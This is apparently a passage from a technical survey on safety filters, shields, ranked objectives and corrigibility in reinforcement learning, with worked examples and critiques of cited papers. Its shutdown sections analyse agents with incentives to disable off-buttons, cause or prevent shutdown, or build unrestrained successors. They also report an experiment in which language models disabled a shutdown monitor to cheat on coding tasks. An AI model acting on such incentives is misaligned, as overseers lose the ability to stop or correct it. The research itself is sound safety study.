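Even the best policy in the patrol tests sometimes entered a forbidden region, because one network had to both pursue the task and avoid the hazards. Designers can separate these jobs by adding a *safety filter*, which checks each action the task policy proposes and replaces any that might leave the agent unable to avoid failure. They build the filter from the failure states and transition probabilities alone, before any user supplies a goal, so no task reward can outweigh it.

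### The largest safe set

The filter has to keep the agent in a safe set, which is a set of states from which it can avoid failure forever. When outcomes are random, every state in the set must have at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in the set. Merging two safe sets for the same failure states gives another safe set, so there is always a largest one.

In a world with finitely many states, a simple procedure finds the largest safe set. It starts with all states that are not failures and removes every state in which each action might lead out of the set. Each removal can take away another state's last safe action, so the procedure repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. In the two-route example, the resulting set contains every state except the hazard. The start belongs to it because of the long route, even though the first step of the short route is not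 a safe action.

For continuous positions and speeds, researchers use a *safety value function*. Let $g(s)$ be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in failure states. Without randomness, the safety value is the worst margin the agent will ever reach if it does its best to stay clear:

$$V_{\text{safe}}(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} g(s_t) = \min\left\{ g(s),\; \max_a V_{\text{safe}}(s') \right\}$$

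The largest safe set consists of the states where this value is not negative. A minimum over time gives a late collision the same weight as an early one, whereas a discounted sum gives it less.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple test world where the answer is known. It amounts to a cart that must stay within 1 metre of the centre of a track and can accelerate or brake by at most 1 metre per second squared. Suppose the cart is 0.6 metres from the centre and moving outwards at 1 metre per second. Its margin is still 0.4 metres, but it needs 0.5 metres to stop, so it will reach 1.1 metres even with full braking. Its safety value is therefore −0.1, which means the failure can no longer be prevented.

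### A theorem that separates safety from reward

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, show what a filter built on the largest safe set can guarantee. An action is safe in a state if all its possible outcomes lie in this set. A *perfect filter* φ turns every proposed action into a safe one and leaves actions that are already safe unchanged. Oh and colleagues assume that a perfect filter exists, that the safe set is not empty and that every run starts inside it. The rewards must be bounded, and neither they nor the transition probabilities may change over time. (There are also technical conditions on continuous spaces.)

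The theorem has three parts:

1. The agent never leaves the safe set, whatever policies a learning algorithm tries out during training.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs also converges when the filter is in place.
3. If a policy is within ε of the best possible value in the filtered world, then, run through the same filter, it is within ε of the best safe policy in the real one.

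The first part follows by induction, since each filtered action taken in the safe set keeps the system there. The second holds because treating the filter as part of the environment gives another MDP with fixed rules and bounded rewards. The algorithm's usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, must still hold in this new MDP.

For the third part, compare the Bellman equation for the best safe policy with the one for the best policy in the filtered world:

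$$V(s) = \max_{a \text{ safe}} \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s') \right\}, \qquad V(s) = \max_{\text{all } a} \left\{ r(s,\varphi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s') \right\}$$

As $a$ ranges over all actions, φ(s,a) ranges over exactly the safe ones. The two maxima are therefore over the same options, so the equations have the same solution.

The filter's construction doesn't depend on any reward, so the first part holds for every later goal, whatever the scale of its rewards. In the two-route example, the filter blocks the short route on the first goal, on goal B and on a goal with rewards a million times larger. The robot earns 4 on the first goal and 40 on goal B, the most that any harmless policy can earn. In a deterministic world, a large enough penalty would keep the agent in the same set, but designers would need to know the range of the user's rewards to choose the penalty's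 size.

The guarantee depends on the robot and its surroundings behaving as they did when the safe set was computed. If a user asks the robot to carry a heavy load, the extra weight may lengthen its braking distance, which would make the filter out of date.

### Acting on a new goal without more training

A filter makes a new policy safe zero-shot, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will perform well. Suppose the robot can also wait at the start, with the usual penalty of 10 per step on goal B, and the filter replaces every blocked action with waiting. A policy trained on goal B without the filter keeps proposing the short route, so the robot waits forever. If the policy trains with the filter in place, proposing the short route adds a penalty of 10 without moving the robot, so the policy learns to take the long route.

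Designers could avoid this extra training by combining the filter with successor features, although Oh and colleagues don't consider this. The filtered world is an MDP with the same transition probabilities for every goal, so the theorems on generalized policy improvement (GPI) apply to it. An agent that learns its library of policies and successor features with the filter in place is guaranteed to stay in the safe set on any new goal that is a weighted sum of the features. If its values are exact, it is also guaranteed to earn at least as much on that goal as its best stored policy.

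Earlier, a robot that had stored only the long route took the short one for goal B. In the filtered world, proposing the short route makes the robot wait one step and then take the long route, for a total value of −10 + 40 = 30. Taking the long route immediately is worth 40, so GPI chooses it. Errors in the learned values could make the robot choose badly but couldn't make it unsafe.

### When no action is free of risk

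A perfect filter blocks an action with a one-in-a-billion risk of failure just as it blocks one that is certain to fail. If the long route also had a tiny chance of ending in the hazard, the filter would block it too and the robot could only wait. If it couldn't wait, the start would lie outside the safe set. When every action everywhere carries some risk, the safe set is empty and the theorem guarantees nothing. This is common in models of real machines. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) points out that staying in a set forever is generally impossible for random systems unless the noise is bounded.

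A *shield* is closely related to a safety filter, and some shields allow a limited probability of failure. *RECREG* (2026) trains a backup policy to be as safe as possible and lets the task policy act as long as the backup could still keep the risk within a given budget. The guarantee is probabilistic and holds if the initial risk is within the budget and the shield checks this condition correctly, which requires accurate estimates of small probabilities. The budget must also cover the whole run, because a shield that allowed new risk at every decision would let the robot on the bridge keep crossing until it fell.

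### Tests with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested their theory in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. A simulated car had to either drive to a goal among four pillars or circle quickly inside a square of walls. Touching a pillar or crossing a wall counted as a violation. They compared two filters, both based on a learned safety value and a learned fallback policy. The value-based filter overrides an action when the learned value is too low. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car comes to a stop without a violation.

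The rollout-based filter had no violations in five training runs on each task. Each run lasted 100,000 steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second. The value-based filter had some violations because of errors in the neural network, but fewer than an ordinary learning algorithm or one that limits expected cost. With both filters, the car's final reward was at least as high as with the unfiltered algorithm. On the circling task, the rollout-based filter led to the highest reward, probably because the car wasted less time on attempts that would have ended at the wall.

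These results support the theorem, but under favourable conditions. The rollout-based filter needs a simulator that matches the environment, and in this test the simulator was also the environment. For the value-based filter, Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the one that best balanced reward and violations. They also gave each task its own safety margin, so the experiments don't test the most useful consequence of the theorem, that one filter can serve many goals.

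### Two safe sets don't always make one

The theorem lets users change goals freely, but designers can't always add safety objectives by computing a safe set for each and keeping the agent in the overlap. An agent may be able to avoid either of two hazards but not both.

Suppose a vehicle that can't brake is driving at 1 metre per second towards two lorries, parked side by side and each 4 metres wide. It can move sideways at up to 1 metre per second. It is 3 metres away and heading for the point where the lorries touch. It can miss the left lorry by steering right and the right lorry by steering left, so its state belongs to the safe set for each lorry. To miss both, it would have to move 4 metres sideways, but in the 3 seconds it has left it can move only 3. It will therefore hit one of the lorries, although each filter on its own would let it drive on.

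For each lorry alone, the doomed states form a triangle in front of it, 2 metres deep. For both lorries together, they form a single triangle 4 metres deep, with twice the combined area of the two small ones. The overlap of the two separate safe sets therefore wrongly includes half of the doomed states. As with the two doors, each value assumes that the agent pursues only one objective. The remedy is to take the smaller of the two margins in every state and compute a single safe set from the result.

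Researchers in *reachability analysis*, the field that deals with computing safe sets, have long studied when separate solutions can be joined. They want to save memory and computation, because the standard method stores a value for every point of a grid. With 100 points per dimension, five dimensions need ten billion values, and *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) describes problems of about this size as intractable. The paper shows how to rebuild the full solution exactly from small ones if the system consists of parts that don't influence each other. A vehicle with a separate motor for each hazard could avoid both at once, but the method doesn't apply to the two lorries, because the vehicle has to avoid both with the same steering.

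*Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (2016) allows parts that share some states, but it requires the unsafe region to be an overlap of simpler regions. A box-shaped obstacle has this form, because a vehicle hits it only if it is within both the box's width and its depth. The two regions can be checked separately because, if every possible control leads into both at a given moment, then every control leads into each of them. Separate checks can miss the danger from two lorries, because every control may lead into one *or* the other even if each lorry could be avoided on its own. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) shows that the method for overlapping regions is conservative when there are disturbances, so the system can avoid the hazard from any state outside the reconstructed danger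 region.

Specialists call the doomed states that a reconstruction misses *leaking corners* because they appear where the boundaries of the separate sets meet. In the example, they start at the point where the two small triangles touch.

The same conflict affects *control barrier functions*, a popular way to build filters. A barrier function $h$ is zero or positive in a safe set, and the filter accepts a control only if $h$ doesn't fall too quickly near the edge:

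$$\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and α is a positive constant. Let $d$ be the vehicle's distance from the lorries, $y$ its position to the right of the point where they touch, and $u$ its speed to the right. To miss the left lorry on its right-hand side, the vehicle must keep $d + y$ from becoming negative. To miss the right lorry on its left-hand side, it must do the same for $d - y$. With α = 1 and $y = 0$, the two conditions are

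$$u \ge 1 - d \qquad\text{and}\qquad u \le d - 1$$

At 3 metres, the two conditions allow any steering. At 1 metre, the vehicle has to go straight ahead. At half a metre, $u$ would have to be at least 0.5 and at most −0.5, so a filter that enforces both conditions has no action left to choose, even though each condition can always be met on its own. Several metres earlier, it was already too late for any steering to keep the vehicle safe.

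### Reaching a goal and staying safe afterwards

A user's goal can create a similar conflict over time. The usual equation for reaching a target while avoiding hazards stops at the target, so an agent may arrive safely at a speed that makes a later crash inevitable. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, found this behaviour in a small grid world. They propose to maximise

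$$\min\left\{ \max_t r(s_t),\; \min_t g(s_t) \right\}$$

where $r$ is positive at the target. This score is positive only if the agent reaches the target at some time and never enters a hazard, before or afterwards.

They prove that the problem can be solved in two stages. The agent first computes the safety value, then solves an ordinary reach-and-avoid problem in which the reward in each state is the smaller of $r$ and the safety value, so a target state counts only if the agent can stay safe from there. The safety value doesn't depend on the target, so the agent can reuse it for later goals but must repeat the second stage for each one. Reaching two targets also splits into stages because the agent can visit one and then the other, whereas it must avoid two hazards at the same time.

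The result holds for deterministic worlds with finitely many states, but it guarantees only that the score is optimal. Suppose the target is inside a hazard, and a robot that stays out can get no closer than a point where $r = -5$, so it scores −5. If the robot enters and reaches the target, where $r = 1$, with a worst margin of −1, it scores −1, so the optimal robot enters. If the user had divided $r$ by 10, staying out would score −0.5 and entering would still score −1, so the optimal robot would stay out. The scale of the user's reward therefore matters again whenever the goal and the safety objective can't both be met. A filter would keep the robot out at either scale.

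For larger problems, Sharpless and colleagues learn the values with neural networks, and the evidence is empirical. Across 1,000 runs in each of several simulations, including a fighter jet and a running robot, their method came first or second in how often it met both objectives. With moderate noise in the running robot's movements, the method beat the second-best one by 8% to 22% on the reach-and-avoid task. With strong noise, all the methods did equally badly.

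### Safety on a simplified model

Another way to reduce the computation is to establish safety on a simpler model and bound the error that the simplification introduces. Rabiei and colleagues consider layered systems such as a quadrotor, whose tilt affects its position but not vice versa. Their policy treats the tilt as directly controllable, and a separate controller makes the real aircraft follow the commanded tilt. They use "zero-shot" to mean moving the policy to the full system without retraining, not giving it new goals.

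If the policy's expected number of unsafe steps on the simple model is at most δ, the full system stays safe for the whole run with probability at least

$$1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0 + \beta D)$$

Here $L$ measures how strongly errors in the tilt affect the motion, $e_0$ is the initial error, and α and β describe how well the controller follows commands. $D$ is an upper bound on the total change in the commanded tilt over the run. The proof adds up the difference between the two models at each step.

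This guarantee is probabilistic and applies only to runs of finite length. With δ = 0.025, $L$ = 0.1, α = β = 0.5, no initial error and $D$ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.925. With $D$ = 10, it gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. A filter that kept the simple model safe would reduce δ to zero for every goal, but $D$ would still depend on how abruptly the user's task makes the aircraft manoeuvre.

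In simulation, the quadrotor had to fly to a point on the edge of the safe region. It failed only with slow, weakly damped controllers. With better controllers, it never failed in runs from 100 starting positions, which is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. Training was also less strict than the theorem requires, because it limited the discounted number of unsafe steps divided by the length of the run. A policy could spend at least 2.5% of every run outside the safe region and still meet that limit.

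### A learned backup with a certain guarantee

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) describes PS2-RL, a method that avoids computing the largest safe set. PS2-RL begins with a small *base set*, such as states close to steady flight, where a simple controller provably keeps the system safe. In the first phase, a neural network learns a backup policy that brings the system into the base set as quickly as possible. The larger safe set consists of all states from which a simulation of the backup policy safely reaches the base set within a fixed time.

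In the second phase, the task policy learns with a filter that changes its actions only as much as needed to keep the backup available. Nobody has to verify the backup network, because the filter relies on it only where the simulation shows that it works. A poor backup shrinks the safe set and reduces the reward but doesn't make the agent unsafe.

The theorem covers any task policy, trained or untrained, that starts in this set. The guarantee holds with certainty if the system model is exact and deterministic and the control rate is fast enough for the checks. The agent may still miss the best safe policy, because its safe set can be smaller than the largest one. For a simulated vehicle, Yun and colleagues found that the learned set covered 98% of the largest safe set on the cross-section they examined, once the backup had enough time.

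The experiments used a vehicle that had to follow a winding path while staying in a lane, and a quadrotor that had to fly a loop while staying under a ceiling. Both paths were designed to leave the safe region, so the goal conflicted with the safety objective. Each figure below comes from 10 trained agents with 1,000 runs each, and "error" is the typical distance from the requested path.

| Method | Vehicle: safe runs / error | Quadrotor: safe runs / error |
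|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% / 0.53 m | 47.3% / 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% / 1.11 m | 99.9% / 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian limit on expected cost | 30.0% / 0.52 m | 58.6% / 1.94 m |
| Control barrier function | 100% / 1.75 m | 100% / 3.71 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% / 0.97 m | 100% / 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% / 0.53 m | 100% / 0.59 m |

When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from the trained quadrotor, no run was safe. The task policy had learned to rely on the filter, so the filter must stay on. When they trained the policy without the filter and added it afterwards, every run was safe, but tracking was 41% to 45% worse. That drop is a practical measure of the performance a user loses by bringing a new goal without retraining.

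To handle two side walls as well as the ceiling, Yun and colleagues had to redesign the base set and retrain both policies, not just add two conditions to the filter. All 10,000 runs were safe, but the typical position error rose from 0.59 to 0.74 metres. Adding a new safety objective therefore takes much more work than adding a new goal.

### Filters learned without a model

Guarantees are harder to obtain without an exact model. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) notes that replacing the grid with a neural network makes larger systems feasible but invalidates all the safety guarantees. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by learning the parameters of a small optimisation problem instead of an unrestricted network. This structure lets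 them formally certify that the learned filter stays safe. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, learn a model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and their filter steers the agent away from unfamiliar regions as well as from failures.

Zhang and colleagues built a filter from two networks. One estimates the worst harm that would follow each action, and the other corrects the task policy's action when the estimate is too high. They cite Oh and colleagues' theorem for a perfect filter but state that it gives no guarantee for their learned one, so the evidence for its safety is purely empirical. They tested it on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk while keeping its whole body out of a protected area, such as the space around a person. With the filter, the humanoid was safe in 99.95% of 4,096 runs, compared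 with 80.37% without a filter, and kept 97% of the reward.

In a harder test, a push at the start of each run made some violations hard to avoid. The robot was safe in 85% of runs with the filter and 22% without it, partly because the filtered robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the protected area. Oh and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover starting states from which failure is unavoidable. In those states, Zhang and colleagues' filter chooses roughly the action with the least predicted harm.

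This filter also relies on a penalty. Training penalizes the correcting network for changing the proposed action and adds a penalty of λ times the predicted harm above the limit. When Zhang and colleagues cut the highest λ to a quarter in the cart example, almost every run became unsafe. But λ is weighed against the size of the correction here, and the range of possible actions limits that size, so designers can choose λ once without knowing the user's reward.

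The harm estimate again discounts the future slightly to make learning stable. Suppose a robot is 0.5 metres clear of a person and certain to end up 0.1 metres inside the protected area and stay there. With a discount factor of 0.99, even a perfectly learned estimate classifies this robot as safe if the violation is 19 or more steps away. A safety margin in the filter can compensate for some of this, but designers have to know how large to make it.

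*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) applies a learned shield to agents that adapt to unfamiliar tasks from experience without further training. The shield makes an action less likely if its predicted cost exceeds what remains of a cost budget. The paper proves that the budget margin after each step is at least the chosen action's current margin, minus one term for errors in the cost estimate and another for errors in predicting the next state. These errors can add up, so if each step loses 0.01, a margin of 1 can disappear within a hundred steps. The bound is also conditional, and even an action predicted to exceed the budget keeps some probability. The shield matched or lowered the average cost in all five test environments and raised the reward in four.

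## Ranking safety strictly above the user's goal

A perfect safety filter blocks every action that carries any risk, so it is no help where all of them do. Designers can instead have the agent keep the risk as low as its situation allows, and consider the user's goal only when several options are equally safe. Such a rule is *lexicographic*, after the way dictionaries order words: the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. If $V_c^\pi$ is expected harm and $V_r^\pi$ is task reward, the agent solves two problems in order:

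$$\Pi_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_\pi V_c^\pi, \qquad \pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{safe}}} V_r^\pi$$

With this ranking, the robot in the two-route example takes the harmless long route for the first goal, for goal B and for a goal with rewards a million times larger. Designers don't need to choose a penalty or know how safe the agent can be. If the long route had a risk of 0.001, the robot would still take it.

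### The price of a strict ranking

The agent will also give up any amount of reward for any reduction in risk. Suppose the long route has a risk of 0.001 and a detour of 60 steps has a risk of 0.000999. On goal B, the robot takes the detour and loses about 540 points of reward to reduce the risk by one in a million. It would never leave the start if it could wait there without any risk.

Errors in learned values make this worse. Suppose the detour is exactly as safe as the long route, but the robot estimates their harm at 0.0001 and 0.0003. It then takes the detour because of this error, whatever the user's goal. Larger errors are dangerous. If the robot estimates the harm at 0.04 for the short route, which passes the hazard, and 0.06 for the long one, it takes the short route regardless of the goal.

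A *tolerance* τ relaxes the ranking. The agent treats all actions whose estimated harm is within τ of the lowest as equally safe, then picks the one with the most task reward. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the estimates for two equally safe actions can differ by as much as 2ε, so τ must be at least 2ε to ensure the agent treats them as equal. But a tolerance also lets the agent choose a somewhat more harmful action to get more task reward. With exact estimates and a τ of 0.15, the robot takes the short route on both goals.

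### Learning a ranked policy

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms that learn such policies. The simplest learns one value function for safety and another for the task. It updates the task value on the assumption that the agent will later choose only among actions that tie for safest. This avoids the overestimates that adding two separately learned values can produce.

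The safety values don't depend on the user's goal, so an agent can keep them when the goal changes. It must learn the task values again, unless it has learned successor features while restricted to the safest actions.

They prove that the learned policy converges to a lexicographically optimal one under five conditions:

1. There are finitely many states and actions.
2. The rewards are bounded.
3. The agent discounts the future, or every run is sure to end.
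4. The learning rates shrink suitably, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state.
5. The tolerance is positive but smaller than the smallest difference in value between two actions.

As printed, the last condition covers all pairs of actions, but it must exclude exact ties. Otherwise no tolerance would satisfy it in the cases where the user's goal matters. The fourth condition means that the agent also tries harmful actions during training, so the guarantee applies only to the final policy.

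Designers rarely know the smallest difference in advance. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance τ and discount factor γ, the discounted harm is at most τ/(1−γ) above the lowest possible. This limit holds whatever the scale of the user's rewards, which no fixed penalty can achieve. But the agent can use the full tolerance at every decision, so with γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001 allows an extra harm of 0.1. On the bridge, where each crossing has a 0.05 probability of a fall, a tolerance of 0.06 lets the robot cross repeatedly.

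Ranking had mixed results in the experiments. In a grid with unsafe squares and occasional random moves, the safest of the lexicographic algorithms earned no reward at all. Two others were about as safe as the better methods that limit expected cost, and earned more. In a simulation of a car crossing a busy junction, no algorithm learned to avoid collisions better than an agent acting at random, but all of them learned to collect more reward. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, but it is the wrong way for a safety objective to fail, because an agent that can't tell which actions are safe goes on to pursue the user's goal.

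### Accepting shutdown

Besides avoiding hazards, a safety objective can require an agent to let its designers switch it off or correct its goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls such an agent *corrigible*. But an agent achieves less of almost any goal once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist.

In Soares and colleagues' model, an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function, $U_N$, describes the normal task and may contain mistakes, and another, $U_S$, rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, builds other agents only if those also obey the button, and otherwise maximises $U_N$.

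The obvious combination uses $U_S$ if someone presses the button and $U_N$ otherwise. Suppose the robot is about to take the long route, and its operators will press the button with probability 0.5 before it sets off. Shutting down is worth $c$. The robot can also disable the button, which takes one extra step, or press it itself.

| Robot's choice | First goal | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 2 + 0.5c | 20 + 0.5c |
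| Disable it | 3 | 30 |
| Press it | c | c |

On the first goal, the robot disables the button if $c$ is below 2 and presses it if $c$ is above 4. On goal B, the limits are 20 and 40, so no value of $c$ works for both goals. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that an agent will, if it can, give up some utility to make the press less likely when $c$ is low enough and more likely when $c$ is high enough.

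### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making the agent indifferent to the press. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent adds a correction to its shutdown utility, which depends on its first action $a$:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a]$$

The agent then expects the utility that $U_N$ would give it without a press, whether or not anyone presses the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 4 on the first goal and 40 on goal B, while disabling it is worth 3 and 30. Because the correction grows with the utilities in the user's goal, disabling the button wastes a step however large those utilities are. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't sacrifice any utility under $U_N$ to change the probability of a press, and that it shuts down if someone presses the button.

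Another remaining problem is that the agent won't sacrifice anything to keep its shutdown working, because the correction makes up for whatever it would lose under $U_S$. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it won't delay its work even slightly to make sure the machines stop when someone presses the button, even if $U_S$ assigns a severe penalty to runaway machines.

The other problem is that the agent has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and the correction makes this plan worth 10. Such an agent could arrange its own shutdown in all but the luckiest outcomes. Soares and colleagues suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve this, but they consider the first problem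 harder.

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) describes a safety layer that makes utility maximisers corrigible and gives them an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. The proof covers a large set of "non-hostile" universes, where nothing is strong enough to break the layer. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, takes the opposite approach and makes shutdown the agent's goal. Such an agent would press its own off-button if it could reach it. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent that wants to be shut down might deliberately cause harm so that people would press the button, but Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious.

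### Ranked utilities with finite weights

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies a ranking to shutdown. In the basic model, an assistant can act at once, which disables its off switch, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. It can also send the person a message. Its five utilities reward it, in order of priority, for:

1. waiting for approval
2. keeping the off switch usable
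3. telling the truth
4. leaving a range of other goals as achievable as before
5. doing the user's task

Although Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, the assistant maximises an ordinary weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, so enough task utility could outweigh everything else. The theorem excludes this by keeping the task utility between $-B$ and $B$ and requiring decreasing weights with

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

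where $c_{\min}$ is the mildest possible penalty for affecting other goals. If $B$ and $|c_{\min}|$ are both 1, the weights 10, 6, 5, 4 and 1 are sufficient. Every optimal policy then waits for approval, tells the truth and avoids side effects, for any task within the range. As with a fixed penalty, designers would have to rescale goal B first.

Much of this result follows from the model's set-up, which rewards the assistant for waiting and ensures that it stops if the person says no. The proof also assumes that the assistant can always find a message that keeps the penalty for side effects at zero, which may be impossible when the approved task itself changes the world.

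A more useful theorem covers learned utilities. If the combined utility is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ and imperfect planning loses at most $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$, then

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le (\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}})\left(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\right)$$

where failure means acting without approval, switching itself off, lying or causing side effects. The margins Δ measure by how much the weights exceed the three requirements. For the weights above they are 4, 4 and 2, so the second bracket equals 1, and two errors of 0.01 allow a failure probability of 5%. Multiplying all the weights by ten would not help, because errors in the individual utilities would count ten times as much. The paper's abstract mentions mean-squared error, but the theorem needs a limit on the largest error over all possible histories,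 which is much harder to establish.

The extension to many rounds is far weaker. It requires each margin to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights plus $B\alpha_5$. The third margin is never more than $\alpha_4$, while $B_{\max}$ is always more than $4\alpha_4$, so γ must be below 1/9. A reward two rounds away then counts for at most about 1% of its value. Clipping rewards, which Nayebi suggests for larger γ, can't extend the argument beyond γ = ½. In the proof, a gain in one round must outweigh a possible later loss of γ/(1−γ) times the full range of that round's reward, and the gain can't exceed that range.

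The bound on failure also multiplies the errors by $\sum_{t<T}\gamma^{-t}$ for $T$ rounds. With γ = 0.05, this factor is about 168,000 after only five rounds. The theorem's guarantee of a net benefit to the human is even less useful, because it holds only if every safe round earns the maximum task utility and there is no error at all.

Soares and colleagues object more generally to adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because an agent that still wants to avoid correction will search for kinds of influence that the designers' definitions miss. They compare such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. Nayebi's separate utilities stop the task from outweighing the definitions, but the accuracy of those definitions depends on training data and evaluation.

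### Acting as if updates could be refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) tries to remove the agent's incentive to preserve its current goal. The agent is first given the ability to refuse any update to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty. Its reward for each action is then the value that action would have under the original goal if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them. Because the agent considers only this immediate reward, it has no incentive to protect its goal for later.

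For the robot on goal B, with shutdown worth nothing under the original goal, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone, refuse shutdown | 40 | 40 |
| Leave the button alone, accept shutdown | 20 | 40 + δ |
| Disable the button, refuse shutdown | 30 | 30 |
| Disable the button, accept shutdown | 30 | 30 + δ |

The robot leaves the button alone and accepts shutdown for any positive δ and any scale of reward. The method also removes the reason to manage the news, because an agent that refuses shutdown gets an average of 5 from the coin whether or not it builds the arm.

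Hudson calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that it survives every authorised update would not change which actions are best. The main theorem is that the transformation makes any goal corrigible, as long as the goal doesn't include its own survival. An agent with the transformed goal also does as well on the original goal as the original agent would, up to the first request for an update. This second part assumes that an agent's goal affects the world only through its actions. The assumption fails if people treat a cooperative agent differently, though Hudson expects the difference to benefit the agent.

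The theorem covers incentives and task reward but does not limit harm. An agent may do great damage before anyone asks it to stop. It also has no reason to protect the shutdown button. If the shortest route runs over the button's cable, the robot will cut the cable, because it values each route as if it could refuse shutdown.

For agents that build other agents, Hudson adds a penalty for a known set of actions that create agents without this property. The penalty is larger than the range of the original goal's values. Designers would have to list the penalized actions, and Hudson leaves a full definition of them to future work.

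In one experiment, agents in a grid had to accept authorised shutdown signals from one tile but prevent signals from another. Each tile sent a signal with probability 0.9. With both tiles active, 89% of the transformed agents accepted the authorised shutdown, compared with at most 9% of those trained by any of four other methods. Another experiment gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected cheating. The models disabled the monitor in 73% of tasks when their goal was to pass without getting caught, and in 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal. But that prompt also included an explicit instruction not to disable the monitor, so the models may only have been following instructions.

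### Treating anything unprecedented as dangerous

These methods all require designers to specify what counts as safe. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead makes the agent wary of events that have never happened before. Its idealised agent considers every world that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to simpler programs. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats rewards as low as $-L$ as possible. Its predicted value is a weighted average of future rewards, so it lies between $-L$ and 1. Whenever this value falls to −1 or below, the agent hands control to a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy. The agent also occasionally follows a randomly chosen mentor to learn from it, and does so less often over time.

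Suppose a program of $K$ bits can recognise some event $E$. One of the worlds that the agent considers matches all its experience so far but gives a reward of $-L$ forever once $E$ occurs. If $E$ has never occurred, no experience counts against this world, and its share of the agent's belief is at least about $2^{-K}$. With $p$ as the probability of such a disaster, the agent's predicted value after $E$ is at most

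$$1 - (L+1)\,p$$

If $L \ge 2^{K+C}$, where $C$ is a constant, this value is below −1. The agent's own policy then never causes $E$ unless a mentor has done so first.

The proof doesn't use the real rewards, so it holds for every later goal whose rewards stay within the range. It also covers simple catastrophes that nobody thought to list. A user's first change of goal may be an unprecedented event, in which case a mentor takes the next step. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. In the first $T$ steps, the expected number of exceptions grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$ for any positive $\epsilon$.

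The guarantee holds only if the mentors themselves never cause the catastrophe. The required $L$ also doubles with every bit needed to describe the event, so for a 100-bit description, $L$ must be at least $10^{30}$ times a constant. The upper limit on how often the agent will need a mentor for safety grows in proportion to $L$, so at that size it would be of little use. And because the agent treats welcome novelties like dangerous ones, it can't be the first to achieve a simply described result that none of its mentors could achieve.

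The agent is also uncomputable, although Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate it. They add that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop. The theorem rules this out only if a short program could recognise from the agent's record of actions and observations that it was building such a successor.

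## What neural-network approximation does to the bounds

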